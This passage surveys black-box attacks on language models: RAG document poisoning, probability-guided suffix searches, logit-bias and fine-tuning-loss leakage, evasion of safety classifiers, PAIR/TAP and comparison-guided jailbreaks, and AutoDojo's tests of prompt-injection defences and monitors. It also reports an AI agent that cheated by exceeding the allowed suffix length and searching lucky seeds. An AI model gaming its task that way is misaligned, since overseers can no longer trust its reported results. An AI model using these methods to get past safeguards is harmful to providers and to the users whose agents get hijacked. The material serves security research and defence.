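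The documents transferred far better than GCG's strings. Those optimised with gpt-oss-120b changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers in 85.9% of the cases where they were retrieved, and those optimised on one commercial retriever reached bge-m3's top five results 75.1% of the time. One likely reason is that the documents are ordinary prose, which retrievers from different developers tend to match to similar queries. The attack also doesn't have to overcome training to refuse, as a jailbreak does, because a RAG system is supposed to repeat what its documents say.

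Poisoned documents written in ordinary prose are also hard to filter out. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out poisoned documents, it caught every GCG string but only 2.6% of MIRAGE's documents. Warning the victim model to distrust odd instructions and formatting reduced the share of changed answers only from 78.3% to 73.1%, which makes sense because MIRAGE's documents contain neither.

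The set-up favours the attacker because the genuine document that MIRAGE rewrites is also in the victim's collection, although the attacker supposedly doesn't know what the collection contains. When MIRAGE started from a paraphrase instead, the joint rate on BioASQ fell from 59% to 52%, so the attack doesn't need the exact text. The success rates also depend on using GPT-5 mini as the judge. An older kind of classifier, which checks whether one text implies another, found the false claim in only 10.4% of the retrieved BioASQ cases. On TiEBe, where human labels were available, GPT-5 mini agreed with them much more closely than the classifier did, which supports the higher figures.

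Chen and colleagues also put two false articles on their own website and asked GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, about the events in them. In one case, GPT-5 cited the site alongside official sources and repeated an invented legal detail. In the other, it noticed that Reuters contradicted the article and suggested that the Reuters report was an early account. The researchers had added the site's address to the pages GPT-5 could consult, so these cases test only whether it would accept the articles as true, not whether an attacker could get a new, unknown site into real search results.

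## Search guided by the victim's probabilities

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't have to rely on a surrogate behaving like it. If the victim also returns probabilities, the attacker can tell which of two failed attempts came closer to working. A score-based attack makes this comparison thousands of times, changing a token or two each time and keeping the change if the score improves.

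### The objective

The attacker fixes a request $x$ and a target output $y$ of $H$ tokens, usually the opening of a compliant reply. The search then looks for the suffix $s$ of $L$ tokens that makes the target most likely:

$$\max_{s\in\mathcal{V}^{L}} \log p(y\mid x\oplus s)=\max_{s\in\mathcal{V}^{L}}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p(y_h\mid x\oplus s\oplus y_{1:h-1}).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, except that the probabilities come from the victim.

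The table shows two token swaps for a target of three tokens, with invented probabilities.

| Suffix | First token | Second token | Third token | Whole target | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting suffix | 2% | 50% | 80% | 0.8% | −4.83 |
| After swap A | 5% | 50% | 80% | 2.0% | −3.91 |
| After swaps A and B | 8% | 20% | 80% | 1.3% | −4.36 |

The search accepts swap A, although the victim would still nearly always refuse. It then rejects swap B, which makes the first token more likely but the whole target less likely. An attacker who saw only the replies would probably have seen three refusals.

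### Getting probabilities out of an API

Some APIs return log-probabilities with each token of a reply, but usually for only a few candidates. According to *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's chat API listed the five most likely tokens at each position in early 2024, and the token an attacker wanted was often missing from the list.

The API also had a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer add a constant to a token's raw score before the model turns the scores into probabilities. Sitawarin's team used it to push the target token into the visible list, and so did Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. If a bias of $b$ gives the token a probability of $p'$, its true probability is

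$$p=\frac{p'}{e^{b}(1-p')+p'}.$$

For example, if a bias of 8 raises the token to 64%, its true probability is about 0.06%.

Recovering one token's probability at a time is slow. The method in *PAL* took two calls per token, and the targets averaged about 18 tokens. Scoring 32 candidates in full would therefore take $2\times18\times32=1{,}152$ calls, and a budget of 25,000 calls would run out after 21 steps. Sitawarin and colleagues saved calls by dropping a candidate if the victim's output departed from the target earlier than it did with the best candidates. Hayase and colleagues stopped scoring a candidate once its running total was too poor, which cut costs by about 30%.

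OpenAI closed this route in March 2024 by making the returned list of top token probabilities ignore the logit bias. As of that May, attackers could still estimate a token's probability by searching for the smallest bias that made it the model's first choice, but this took many more queries.

### Proposals from a surrogate, scores from the victim

GCG needs gradients to shortlist token swaps but not to test them. Hayase and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ) attack therefore shortlists swaps on a surrogate model and tests them on the victim.

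GCQ keeps a list of the 128 best suffixes found so far. It takes the best one and makes 8,192 copies, each with one random token changed. The surrogate scores all of them, which uses no queries, and only the best 32 go to the victim. A new suffix joins the list if it beats the worst one there.

The goal was to make the victim, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, output an exact harmful string, which is harder than a jailbreak. There were 574 target strings. The surrogate was Mistral 7B, a base model without safety training. A suffix doesn't have to overcome any refusal training to work on Mistral 7B, so it would have been a poor choice for a no-query attack, but its scores were good enough to weed out bad swaps.

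GCQ produced the exact string for 79.6% of targets for up to 10 cents each, and for 86.0% for up to 20 cents each. The whole experiment cost $80. Much of this success depended on starting the search from the target string, repeated as often as it would fit into 20 tokens. For 28% of the targets, this repetition worked without any search. With random starting tokens, the attack succeeded on only two of the first 20 targets.

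The attack's success rate was 97.9% for targets of up to 20 tokens and fell sharply for longer ones. When the researchers retried 39 long targets on which it had failed, using 40-token prompts and a spending limit of $2 per target, it succeeded on all of them.

Using the victim's scores made a large difference in a test on open models, with Vicuna 13B as the surrogate and Vicuna 7B as the victim. GCQ got the victim to output 38.8% of the target strings, while suffixes that GCG had optimised on the surrogate alone produced none. This test allowed nearly 400 times as many queries as the one on GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker who pays for queries could achieve.

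PAL, short for "proxy-guided attack on LLMs", aims for an ordinary jailbreak. At each step, it uses gradients from a surrogate, Vicuna-7B, to propose 128 candidates, and keeps the 32 with the lowest loss on the surrogate. The attacker then queries the victim to score these, and starts the next step from the best one. The attacker can also fine-tune the surrogate on the victim's replies during the search, to make it behave more like the victim.

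Sitawarin and colleagues tried PAL on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25,000 queries for each. Two of the researchers read the replies and counted an attack as successful if any reply during the search was clearly harmful. The table gives the success rate and the average estimated cost of the first success. The costs for Llama-2-7B assume OpenAI's prices.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 |
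|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, surrogate unchanged | 48%, $1.54 | 78%, $0.24 | 70%, $0.53 |
| PAL, surrogate fine-tuned | 42%, $1.93 | 84%, $0.40 | 74%, $0.88 |
| Random proposals, no surrogate | 26%, $0.60 | not tested | not tested |
| TAP, using only replies | 4%, $3.85 | 80%, $1.34 | 58%, $1.68 |

Fine-tuning the surrogate had little effect on the number of successes, adding two or three out of 50 on GPT-3.5 and losing three on Llama-2, and it raised the cost every time. PAL succeeded far more often than TAP on Llama-2-7B, which was unusually hard to jailbreak, but not on the older GPT-3.5. TAP's figures for those two models come from its own paper, which used a slightly different measure of success.

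PAL could succeed without getting the victim to repeat the target string exactly, which happened in only six of its 37 successes against the newer GPT-3.5 with a fine-tuned surrogate. In other cases the model agreed in different words or went straight to the harmful content.

### Random search on a single token

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked models without using a surrogate. They started with a hand-written jailbreak template, sometimes adapted to the victim, and added a suffix of 25 tokens. Their search changes the suffix at random, queries the victim for the log-probability of one token, a word of agreement at the start of the reply, and keeps changes that raise it. A run can last 10,000 iterations, and some attacks needed several runs.

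Scoring one token takes far less computation than scoring a whole sentence, but it gives the search less information. In the earlier example, a search that scores only the first token would accept swap B, because the swap made that token more likely.

The attack succeeded on every request against many models, including Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B and all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, with GPT-4 as the judge. PAL succeeded on 48% of requests against the smallest Llama-2. The gap can't be attributed to the search method, because PAL used no template and humans judged its results.

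### How much gradients help

In 2024, two teams improved GCG enough to beat the original without using gradients. Hayase and colleagues tried one swap at each position and then concentrated on the most promising position. With random proposals instead of gradients, their version beat the original GCG by about 30% on Vicuna 7B. Sitawarin and colleagues' improved version without gradients succeeded 78% of the time after 1,000 steps on Llama-2-7B, against 56% for the original. But the fairer comparison is with their improved version that used gradients, which succeeded 94% of the time.

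*Claudini* (2026) reports a test in which gradients mattered far more. The researchers gave 33 published methods the same amount of computation and used each to try to force open models to output ten randomly chosen tokens. They removed anything specific to jailbreaking, including the template and prepared starting suffixes that Andriushchenko's team had used. Averaged over five models, that team's random search ended with a loss of 12.33, compared with 4.43 for GCG (lower is better).

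Making a model output random tokens is much harder than making it start its reply agreeably, and according to the paper, a low rank in this test doesn't mean a method is weak in practice. Random search may do well on jailbreaks because a good template has already brought the model close to complying.

The main experiment in *Claudini* used AI agents to invent better attack algorithms. The agents received the existing methods and their results, then wrote a new search program, ran it, and revised it according to the loss. They didn't write any adversarial text themselves. Over about 100 attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 brought the average loss down to 1.85.

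These programs also worked on more realistic tasks. The best ones made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. However, one harmless word is a much easier target than a complete tool call. In separate runs, agents developed programs to get harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety classifier from OpenAI. The best program succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

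Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. An agent that started with only GCG reached a loss of 2.12 on one model, while one that started with the full library of known methods reached 0.12. In one run, the agent eventually cheated by making the suffix longer than allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss on its training request but didn't help on new ones.

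All of these programs need the victim's gradients, so nobody can run them against an ordinary API. The loop that produced them needs only a numerical measure of success to optimize, so an agent could in principle use it to design score-only attacks too.

### Scores from safety classifiers

Some safety filters return a confidence score, which an attacker can try to lower in the same way. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, gave a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. Hayase and colleagues attacked it without a surrogate model. They minimised the sum of the scores, so they didn't need to know the thresholds at which the service flagged a text.

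They searched for one 20-token suffix that would lower the scores of 20 harmful strings at once. When they added it to 554 other strings, 99.2% passed without a flag. About a third of the full set had passed with no suffix. The search took only 2,000 requests, but each carried 32 texts, so the service scored about 64,000 texts, which was free at the time.

### The loss from a fine-tuning service

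A provider that hides all token probabilities can still reveal them through its fine-tuning service. Such services report the training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the customer's example answers. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss to attack Google's Gemini models.

The attacker uploads a fine-tuning example that pairs a prompt containing a candidate injection with the output the attacker wants. The attacker sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, to almost zero. Fine-tuning then leaves the model practically unchanged, so the reported loss measures how likely the original model was to produce that output.

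Google's service shuffled the examples before reporting their losses, so the attacker also had to work out which loss belonged to which candidate. The shuffle was the same for every dataset of a given size. Labunets and colleagues uploaded many copies of one prompt, each with a more heavily corrupted answer than the last. The losses should rise with the corruption, so sorting the losses revealed the order, with about 7–8% of positions wrong.

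The reported loss was still noisy because it included an unknown amount that depended on the prompt. This mattered most when the target was short. In small tests with ten candidates, the candidate with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few, but not always the best.

The attack added 20 tokens before and 20 after an existing hand-written injection. In each of 45 rounds, the attacker used one fine-tuning call to find the best position to change and a second to test 1,000 versions of the text at that position. This took 90 calls per injection, which together returned about 90,000 losses. The attacker also needed the system prompt and the user's question, because both were part of the uploaded examples.

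The researchers tested 40 injections from a public benchmark. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Victim | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The control accounts for nearly half of the improvement. Both searches kept the best text from any round, so trying many versions helped even when the numbers were meaningless. The texts also worked on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the control did about as well as the real attack there.

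Fine-tuning was free, and the attacks cost less than $10 in total, but each injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Google responded in early April 2025 by raising the minimum learning rate and requiring batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. OpenAI had raised its minimum learning rate around January but still accepted batches of one. Labunets and colleagues argue that such limits also inconvenience honest customers, who sometimes need small learning rates.

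### What providers reveal

OpenAI and Google have restricted some of these numbers, but other companies sell models whose main output is a probability. Liu, Wang and Xiao attacked one of these models, TypeSafe's Jev, in *FlipJev* (2026). The table gives the latest record of each service in the studies above.

| Service | Numbers returned | Date of record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI chat API | Log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens | Early 2025 |
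| Cohere | Log-probabilities of all tokens | Early 2025 |
| Google Gemini API | No log-probabilities | Early 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI | Average log-probability of a reply | Early 2025 |
| Anthropic | No log-probabilities | Early 2024 |
| TypeSafe Jev | Probability of each answer option | October 2026 |

Only the last row shows what a provider exposed in 2026. The others may be out of date, as OpenAI's repeated changes suggest.

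### Models that return option probabilities

Jev is a *typed decision model*, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. If a developer asks whether an e-mail is spam, it returns a probability for yes and one for no. Developers use it to sort content and to check what agents do. TypeSafe can't simply hide the probabilities, because customers pay for them.

Jev answers in about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker model that writes each new attempt would be the slowest part of a search. Liu and colleagues used quick random edits instead. Their search keeps the 16 best suffixes and makes 64 new ones at a time by inserting, deleting, replacing or moving words. It selects for suffixes that raise the probability of the wrong answer. Suffixes can be at most 32 tokens long. They also can't mention the subject of the question, so the correct answer stays the same.

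Common hand-written injections never changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests. The search guided by the victim's probabilities changed the correct answer for 58 of 180 documents, using up to 2,000 queries and about two minutes per document. Jev charges about four cents per million input tokens, so 2,000 queries of 500 tokens each would cost about four cents.

The researchers also looked for suffixes that worked on many documents, by averaging the probability over ten documents. One such suffix per dataset changed the answer for 43% of new documents. A suffix found on scientific papers changed the answer for 90–100% of documents in five other datasets with different questions. An attacker could therefore develop a suffix on their own Jev account and use it on somebody else's application without querying that application.

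Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a search. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested 34 fixed attack strings on Laya, an open model of the same kind, behind a filter that cleaned up suspicious text. The average string succeeded on 18% of items, but at least one of the 34 worked on 84% of items. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been more than 99%, so some items were evidently resistant to nearly everything. Hiding the probabilities would not stop this attack, because the attacker only has to see which option the model chose.

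## Search guided only by the victim's replies

Many providers return only text, so the searches described above have no numerical score to improve. An attacker can instead have a second model read the replies, or ask the victim to compare two attempts. An attacker who cannot see even the replies can count how many attempts succeed.

### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which automates what a persistent human would do. It uses an attacker model, the victim and a judge model in a loop:

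1. The attacker model reads the request that the victim should answer and writes a candidate jailbreak.
2. The victim receives the candidate in a fresh conversation and replies.
3. The judge model reads the candidate and the reply, and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a failure, the program adds the candidate, the reply and the score to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model assesses what went wrong and writes a revised candidate.

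Only the second step queries the victim. The attacker model is given the whole history of attempts, while the victim receives each attempt without the earlier ones.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each for up to three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. They chose many short runs because most successes came in the first or second round, and in runs of more than 50 rounds the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Since the first round uses no feedback, part of PAIR's success must come from starting afresh many times, which is also how Best-of-N sampling works.

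In tests against models that are now old, PAIR used Mixtral, an open model, to write the prompts. It succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4. Successful runs on these three models took between 10 and 24 queries on average, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama-2-7B and at most 3% against two early Claude models.

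A more capable attacker model did not always succeed more often. Against Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 succeeded 69% of the time as the attacker, while Vicuna-13B itself succeeded 78% of the time. Chao and colleagues attributed the difference to GPT-3.5's safety training and its trouble with the required output format.

The judge affects both the search and the reported result. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but it labelled 16% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues instead used Llama Guard, which made this mistake only 7% of the time but missed 47% of real jailbreaks. PAIR's success rates may therefore be too low, and some runs probably continued after they had succeeded.

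### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into TAP, the method that outperformed GCG in the agent tests described earlier. TAP explores several revisions of each prompt and discards the weak ones. In each round:

1. The attacker model writes four revisions of every surviving prompt.
2. The judge model removes revisions that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request.
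3. The victim answers each remaining prompt.
4. The judge model scores the replies from 1 to 10, and a 10 ends the search.
5. If nothing scored 10, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

Again, only the third step queries the victim. The off-topic check comes before it so that useless prompts don't use up queries. With a limit of ten rounds, a search that never succeeds can send at most 340 queries: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight. The judge's score guides the search as a probability did in the previous section, but it is another model's rating of the reply and doesn't measure the victim's internal state.

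Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge for both. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries to the victim.

| Victim | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0%, 60.0 | 4%, 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60%, 39.6 | 90%, 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44%, 47.1 | 84%, 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 40.3 | 94%, 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24%, 55.0 | 60%, 116.2 |

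Most of TAP's gain came from branching. On GPT-4 Turbo, a version that wrote only one revision at a time succeeded on 48% of requests, even with 40 runs per request. A version without the off-topic check succeeded on 72% but needed 55.4 queries on average. It may have done worse than the full method because off-topic prompts sometimes took all ten places, leaving no room for useful ones.

TAP has been less reliable on newer models and harder tasks. In prompt-injection tests by Hofer and colleagues, for example, it rarely succeeded on GPT-5. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each injection from the agent's first response, before it was clear whether the agent would finish the action. It identified every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it predicted on Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. A high score ended the search, so some searches probably stopped at injections that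 didn't work.

The attacker model can also refuse to help. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the searches that found no successful injection ended in a refusal or an empty text. Hofer and colleagues then changed its instructions, which lowered the figure to 23%. In some cases, GPT-5-mini returned a correctly formatted injection that warned the victim not to trust it.

### Asking the victim to compare two attempts

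PAIR and TAP both use another model to estimate how close an attempt came to succeeding. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gets this estimate from the victim instead.

Asking the model to rate its own confidence is the obvious way to guide the search, but it fails. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images, so they could compare its answers with its true scores. They altered a picture of a dog step by step to make the model less sure that the picture showed a dog, and at each step asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. Nearly every answer was 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to reveal the small improvements that a search relies on. Models also often refused to rate jailbreak prompts.

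Comparisons worked much better. The researchers showed the model two versions of the picture and asked which was less likely to contain a dog. The model only had to rank the two, which doesn't require a consistent scale. It sometimes chose the worse version, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it rejected a real improvement, which wastes a query but doesn't undo earlier progress.

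For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the search changes a suffix $s_t$ attached to the attacker's text $x$. At each step it replaces a random stretch of the suffix with random tokens to make a new version $s'$, shows the victim both versions, and applies the rule

$$s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}s' & \text{if the victim says } x\oplus s' \text{ is closer to the goal,}\\ s_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

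This is hill climbing, like the random search used by Zhang and colleagues' predecessors, but it is guided by the victim's choice instead of its log-probability. The attacker also tests the best version in a real attempt. The method needs no surrogate or attacker model, and its average number of queries ranged from 5 to 450, depending on the task and the victim.

The table shows success rates on 50 harmful requests and 56 injection tests. The log-probability column shows the success rates of the same kind of search when guided by the victim's true scores, where the provider offered them.

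| Attack and victim | Before the search | Using log-probabilities | Using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% |
| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% |
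| Injection, Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Injection, GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Injection, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Injection, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Injection, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

The two kinds of search differed by a single test on GPT-4o and by a single test on GPT-4o mini, but the search that used comparisons did far better on GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pushing the model towards an agreeable opening triggered its defences, while asking it to compare two prompts looked harmless.

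The jailbreaks took few queries, from an average of 4.9 on GPT-4.1 mini to 79.3 on Claude Sonnet 4, partly because they started from templates that Andriushchenko's team had written for particular models. When the search started from a random suffix, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78% and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. It is also unclear how much the comparisons contributed when a search lasted only five queries. The attack on Gemini's fine-tuning service was compared with a control search guided by random numbers, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

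Larger models usually gave more useful comparisons. On altered images, the attack fooled the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL 5.3% of the time, the 7-billion version 21.0% and the 72-billion version 47.4%. The smallest model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order. When the attack used log-probabilities instead, the largest model was the hardest to fool, so its vulnerability to the comparison attack seems to come from answering the comparisons well.

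The trend has exceptions. Results for two Llama models of very different sizes differed by one image out of 57, and Claude Opus 4 was harder to fool than Claude Haiku 3.5. A model can also refuse the task, as GPT-4o mini did whenever the researchers asked it to compare jailbreak prompts.

### AutoDojo's search by counting successes

AutoDojo, built by Ma and colleagues, guides its search using only the number of sessions each text hijacks. It starts with seed texts from existing attacks, including some written by attackers updated by reinforcement learning. AutoDojo plants each seed, counts the hijacked sessions and records the results in a ranked history. In each round, an attacker model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests) reads the five best texts with their counts and writes a diagnosis of why they did well or badly and what kind of defence might be present. It then writes one new text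 by revising a leading entry, combining two or trying a new style. AutoDojo tests the new text in the same way and adds its count to the history. If recent changes have stopped helping, the program makes the attacker model switch approach.

The attacker interacts with the victim only to plant a text and count how many sessions it hijacks. A count is more informative than a single yes or no because one success could be luck. If one text hijacks two of 20 sessions and a revision hijacks six of 20, the revision is probably better.

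After six rounds, AutoDojo returns its best new text. It cannot return a seed, even if a seed did better, because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what the search adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best.

### Ten defences tested with AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using 389 combinations of a user task and an attack goal from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. For comparison, they used AgentDojo's fixed, hand-written injection. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, including the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack.

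| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Fixed injection | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warns the agent about instructions in data | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks where outside data begins and ends | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
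| ProtectAI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injections | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy based on the request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Controls where tool arguments come from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments taken from outside data | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

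PIGuard stopped every fixed injection, but AutoDojo's texts had a 28.0% success rate against it. PIGuard looks for sentences that read like instructions, and the attacker model learned to avoid writing them. In one banking task, the successful text looked like ordinary payment details on a bill, so PIGuard did not flag it and the agent paid the attacker. Banking accounted for most of the rise in success, with AutoDojo succeeding in 56.3% of cases there, compared with 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel.

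With PIGuard as the defence, AutoDojo succeeded most often against GPT-4o-mini, and between 0.8% and 10.5% of the time against the other four models. It succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a low success rate on that model is little evidence that a defence works.

Attacks against CaMeL had a success rate of zero on GPT-4o-mini and no more than 1.8% on any model. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model reads the outside data but can't call tools. CaMeL then checks the origin of every value passed to a tool, and rewording an injection doesn't change where its text came from. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 66.7%.

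AutoDojo did not weaken Progent or ROPE either, and both reduced task completion far less on these tasks. However, on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the share GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, the model completed 43.3%, and 2.9% of attacks succeeded. Four of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an outside test would be useful. The figures for Progent and DRIFT may understate the risk, because AutoDojo searched for attacks against versions that used a cheaper helper model than the final test did. All the results are from single runs.

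Vague user requests made attacks easier. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user left to outside content. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request gave every detail, such as a new address to put on file. The rate rose to 31.1% where the request named the action but left details to a document, such as a request to pay an attached bill, and to 54.2% where it asked the agent to do whatever a to-do list said.

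An agent told to follow a to-do list has no clear way to tell an injected item from a real one, and the injected item can be a plain entry with no suspicious commands. But the 54.2% comes from only 24 cases, built on four user tasks. None of those tasks were in the travel environment, where attacks were hardest, so some of the gap may reflect the environment. The same pattern appeared in only two of AgentDyn's three environments. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% for all three kinds of request.

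### What hiding probabilities achieves

Hiding probabilities blocks attacks such as GCQ and PAL, which read the victim's scores directly, and makes some goals much harder. When Zhang and colleagues altered images to fool GPT-4o mini, they succeeded 87.7% of the time with log-probabilities and 50.8% with comparisons. On the smallest Qwen model, the rates were 93.0% and 5.3%. Getting the victim to produce one exact string is also much harder, because PAIR and TAP search for any harmful reply and have no precise way to steer towards particular words.

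Hiding log-probabilities now seems to offer little protection against ordinary jailbreaks and injections. Attacks guided by comparisons did about as well as those guided by log-probabilities, or better, on every text model where Zhang and colleagues tried both. Older results favored defenders more, since PAL, which uses log-probabilities, did far better on Llama-2-7B than TAP, which doesn't. The newer attack started from a strong template, so the change isn't entirely due to comparisons.

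A provider could also train its models to refuse comparisons that would help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but warn that it could interfere with honest uses. Developers testing their own prompts have good reason to ask a model which of two versions would work better. These refusals would not affect AutoDojo, which never asks the victim about the attack.

### Rate limits and account bans

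Limiting queries works best against searches that need thousands of them, but the attacks in this section often need fewer than an ordinary customer sends in a day. Against GPT-4o-mini defended by PIGuard, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, gave an attacker only ten queries to make a fact-checking system misjudge a claim without changing the claim's meaning. The attacker learned only whether the system called each version true or false. One model rewrote the claim, and another revised the first model's instructions after each failure. The researchers tested the attack with 500 political claims on three modern systems, which searched the web for evidence and used a language model to weigh it.

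| System | Rewriting without feedback | Feedback on the last attempt | Feedback on all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |

Most successes needed only repeated rewriting, without feedback. The full history helped most on ICL, where it added about ten percentage points. The attack achieved 60–75% of its final success within four attempts, so halving the budget would have stopped fairly few of the successful rewrites.

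Query limits have more effect when the victim is well defended, because the search then takes longer. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, gave a version of PAIR up to 9,600 queries per harmful request to get past a safety classifier that returned only "allowed" or "blocked". But an attacker can spread that many queries over many accounts, so no single account reaches the limit or looks suspicious enough to ban. The author of a planted document may have no account with the victim's operator, since other people's agents read the text.

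Providers can instead look for similar queries across all accounts. Sabolić and colleagues tested a monitor that groups queries by meaning. Once a group has five queries, a language model checks a sample of them together for signs of an attack. If it finds them, the monitor blocks every later query in the group. PAIR got 80% of 35 harmful requests past the classifier without the monitor and 9% with it. Attackers who adapted to the monitor reached success rates of up to 100%. Blocking a whole group can also shut out ordinary users who ask about the same subject.

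*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a similar monitor, tested on simulated cyberattacks spread over many accounts. The monitor caught 65.8% of the misuse, compared with 55% for one that judged each request separately. Both raised false alarms on 1.47% of harmless traffic.

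## Fine-tuning a copy of the victim on its outputs

The attacks in the last two sections send trial attacks to the victim. An attacker can instead spend queries on ordinary inputs, and use what comes back to train a surrogate that behaves like the victim. This is called imitation, and it has four steps:

1. Send the victim a set of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Turn the outputs into training labels.
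3. Fine-tune a model on those labels.
4. Attack this copy, usually with gradients, and use the finished text on the victim.

Attacking the copy uses no further queries, and the attacker can reuse it for many attacks. An unmodified public model also provides gradients and requires no queries at all, but it hasn't been trained to imitate the victim. In PAL, a jailbreak attack, fine-tuning the surrogate on the victim's replies made little difference. Most of the evidence that imitation helps comes from attacks on search systems.

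These systems often work in two stages, and researchers have copied the models used in both. A fast retriever picks candidate passages from a large collection, and a slower ranking model then reads each candidate alongside the query and puts them in order.

### From a ranked list to training labels

In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) copied two ranking models, BERT-Large and MiniLM. Their attacker sees the order of the passages but not their scores.

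Suppose the victim ranks four hotel reviews in the order A, B, C, D. That list contains six comparisons: A above B, C, and D; B above C and D; and C above D. The attacker only needs to know that the victim ranked A above B, not whether A is a good answer. Each pair also appears in reverse with the opposite label, which keeps the two labels balanced.

A list of $n$ passages gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 passages give 45 pairs and 29 passages give 406. Liu and colleagues took about 400 pairs for each of roughly 7,000 real Bing queries, which gave them about 2.7 million training examples.

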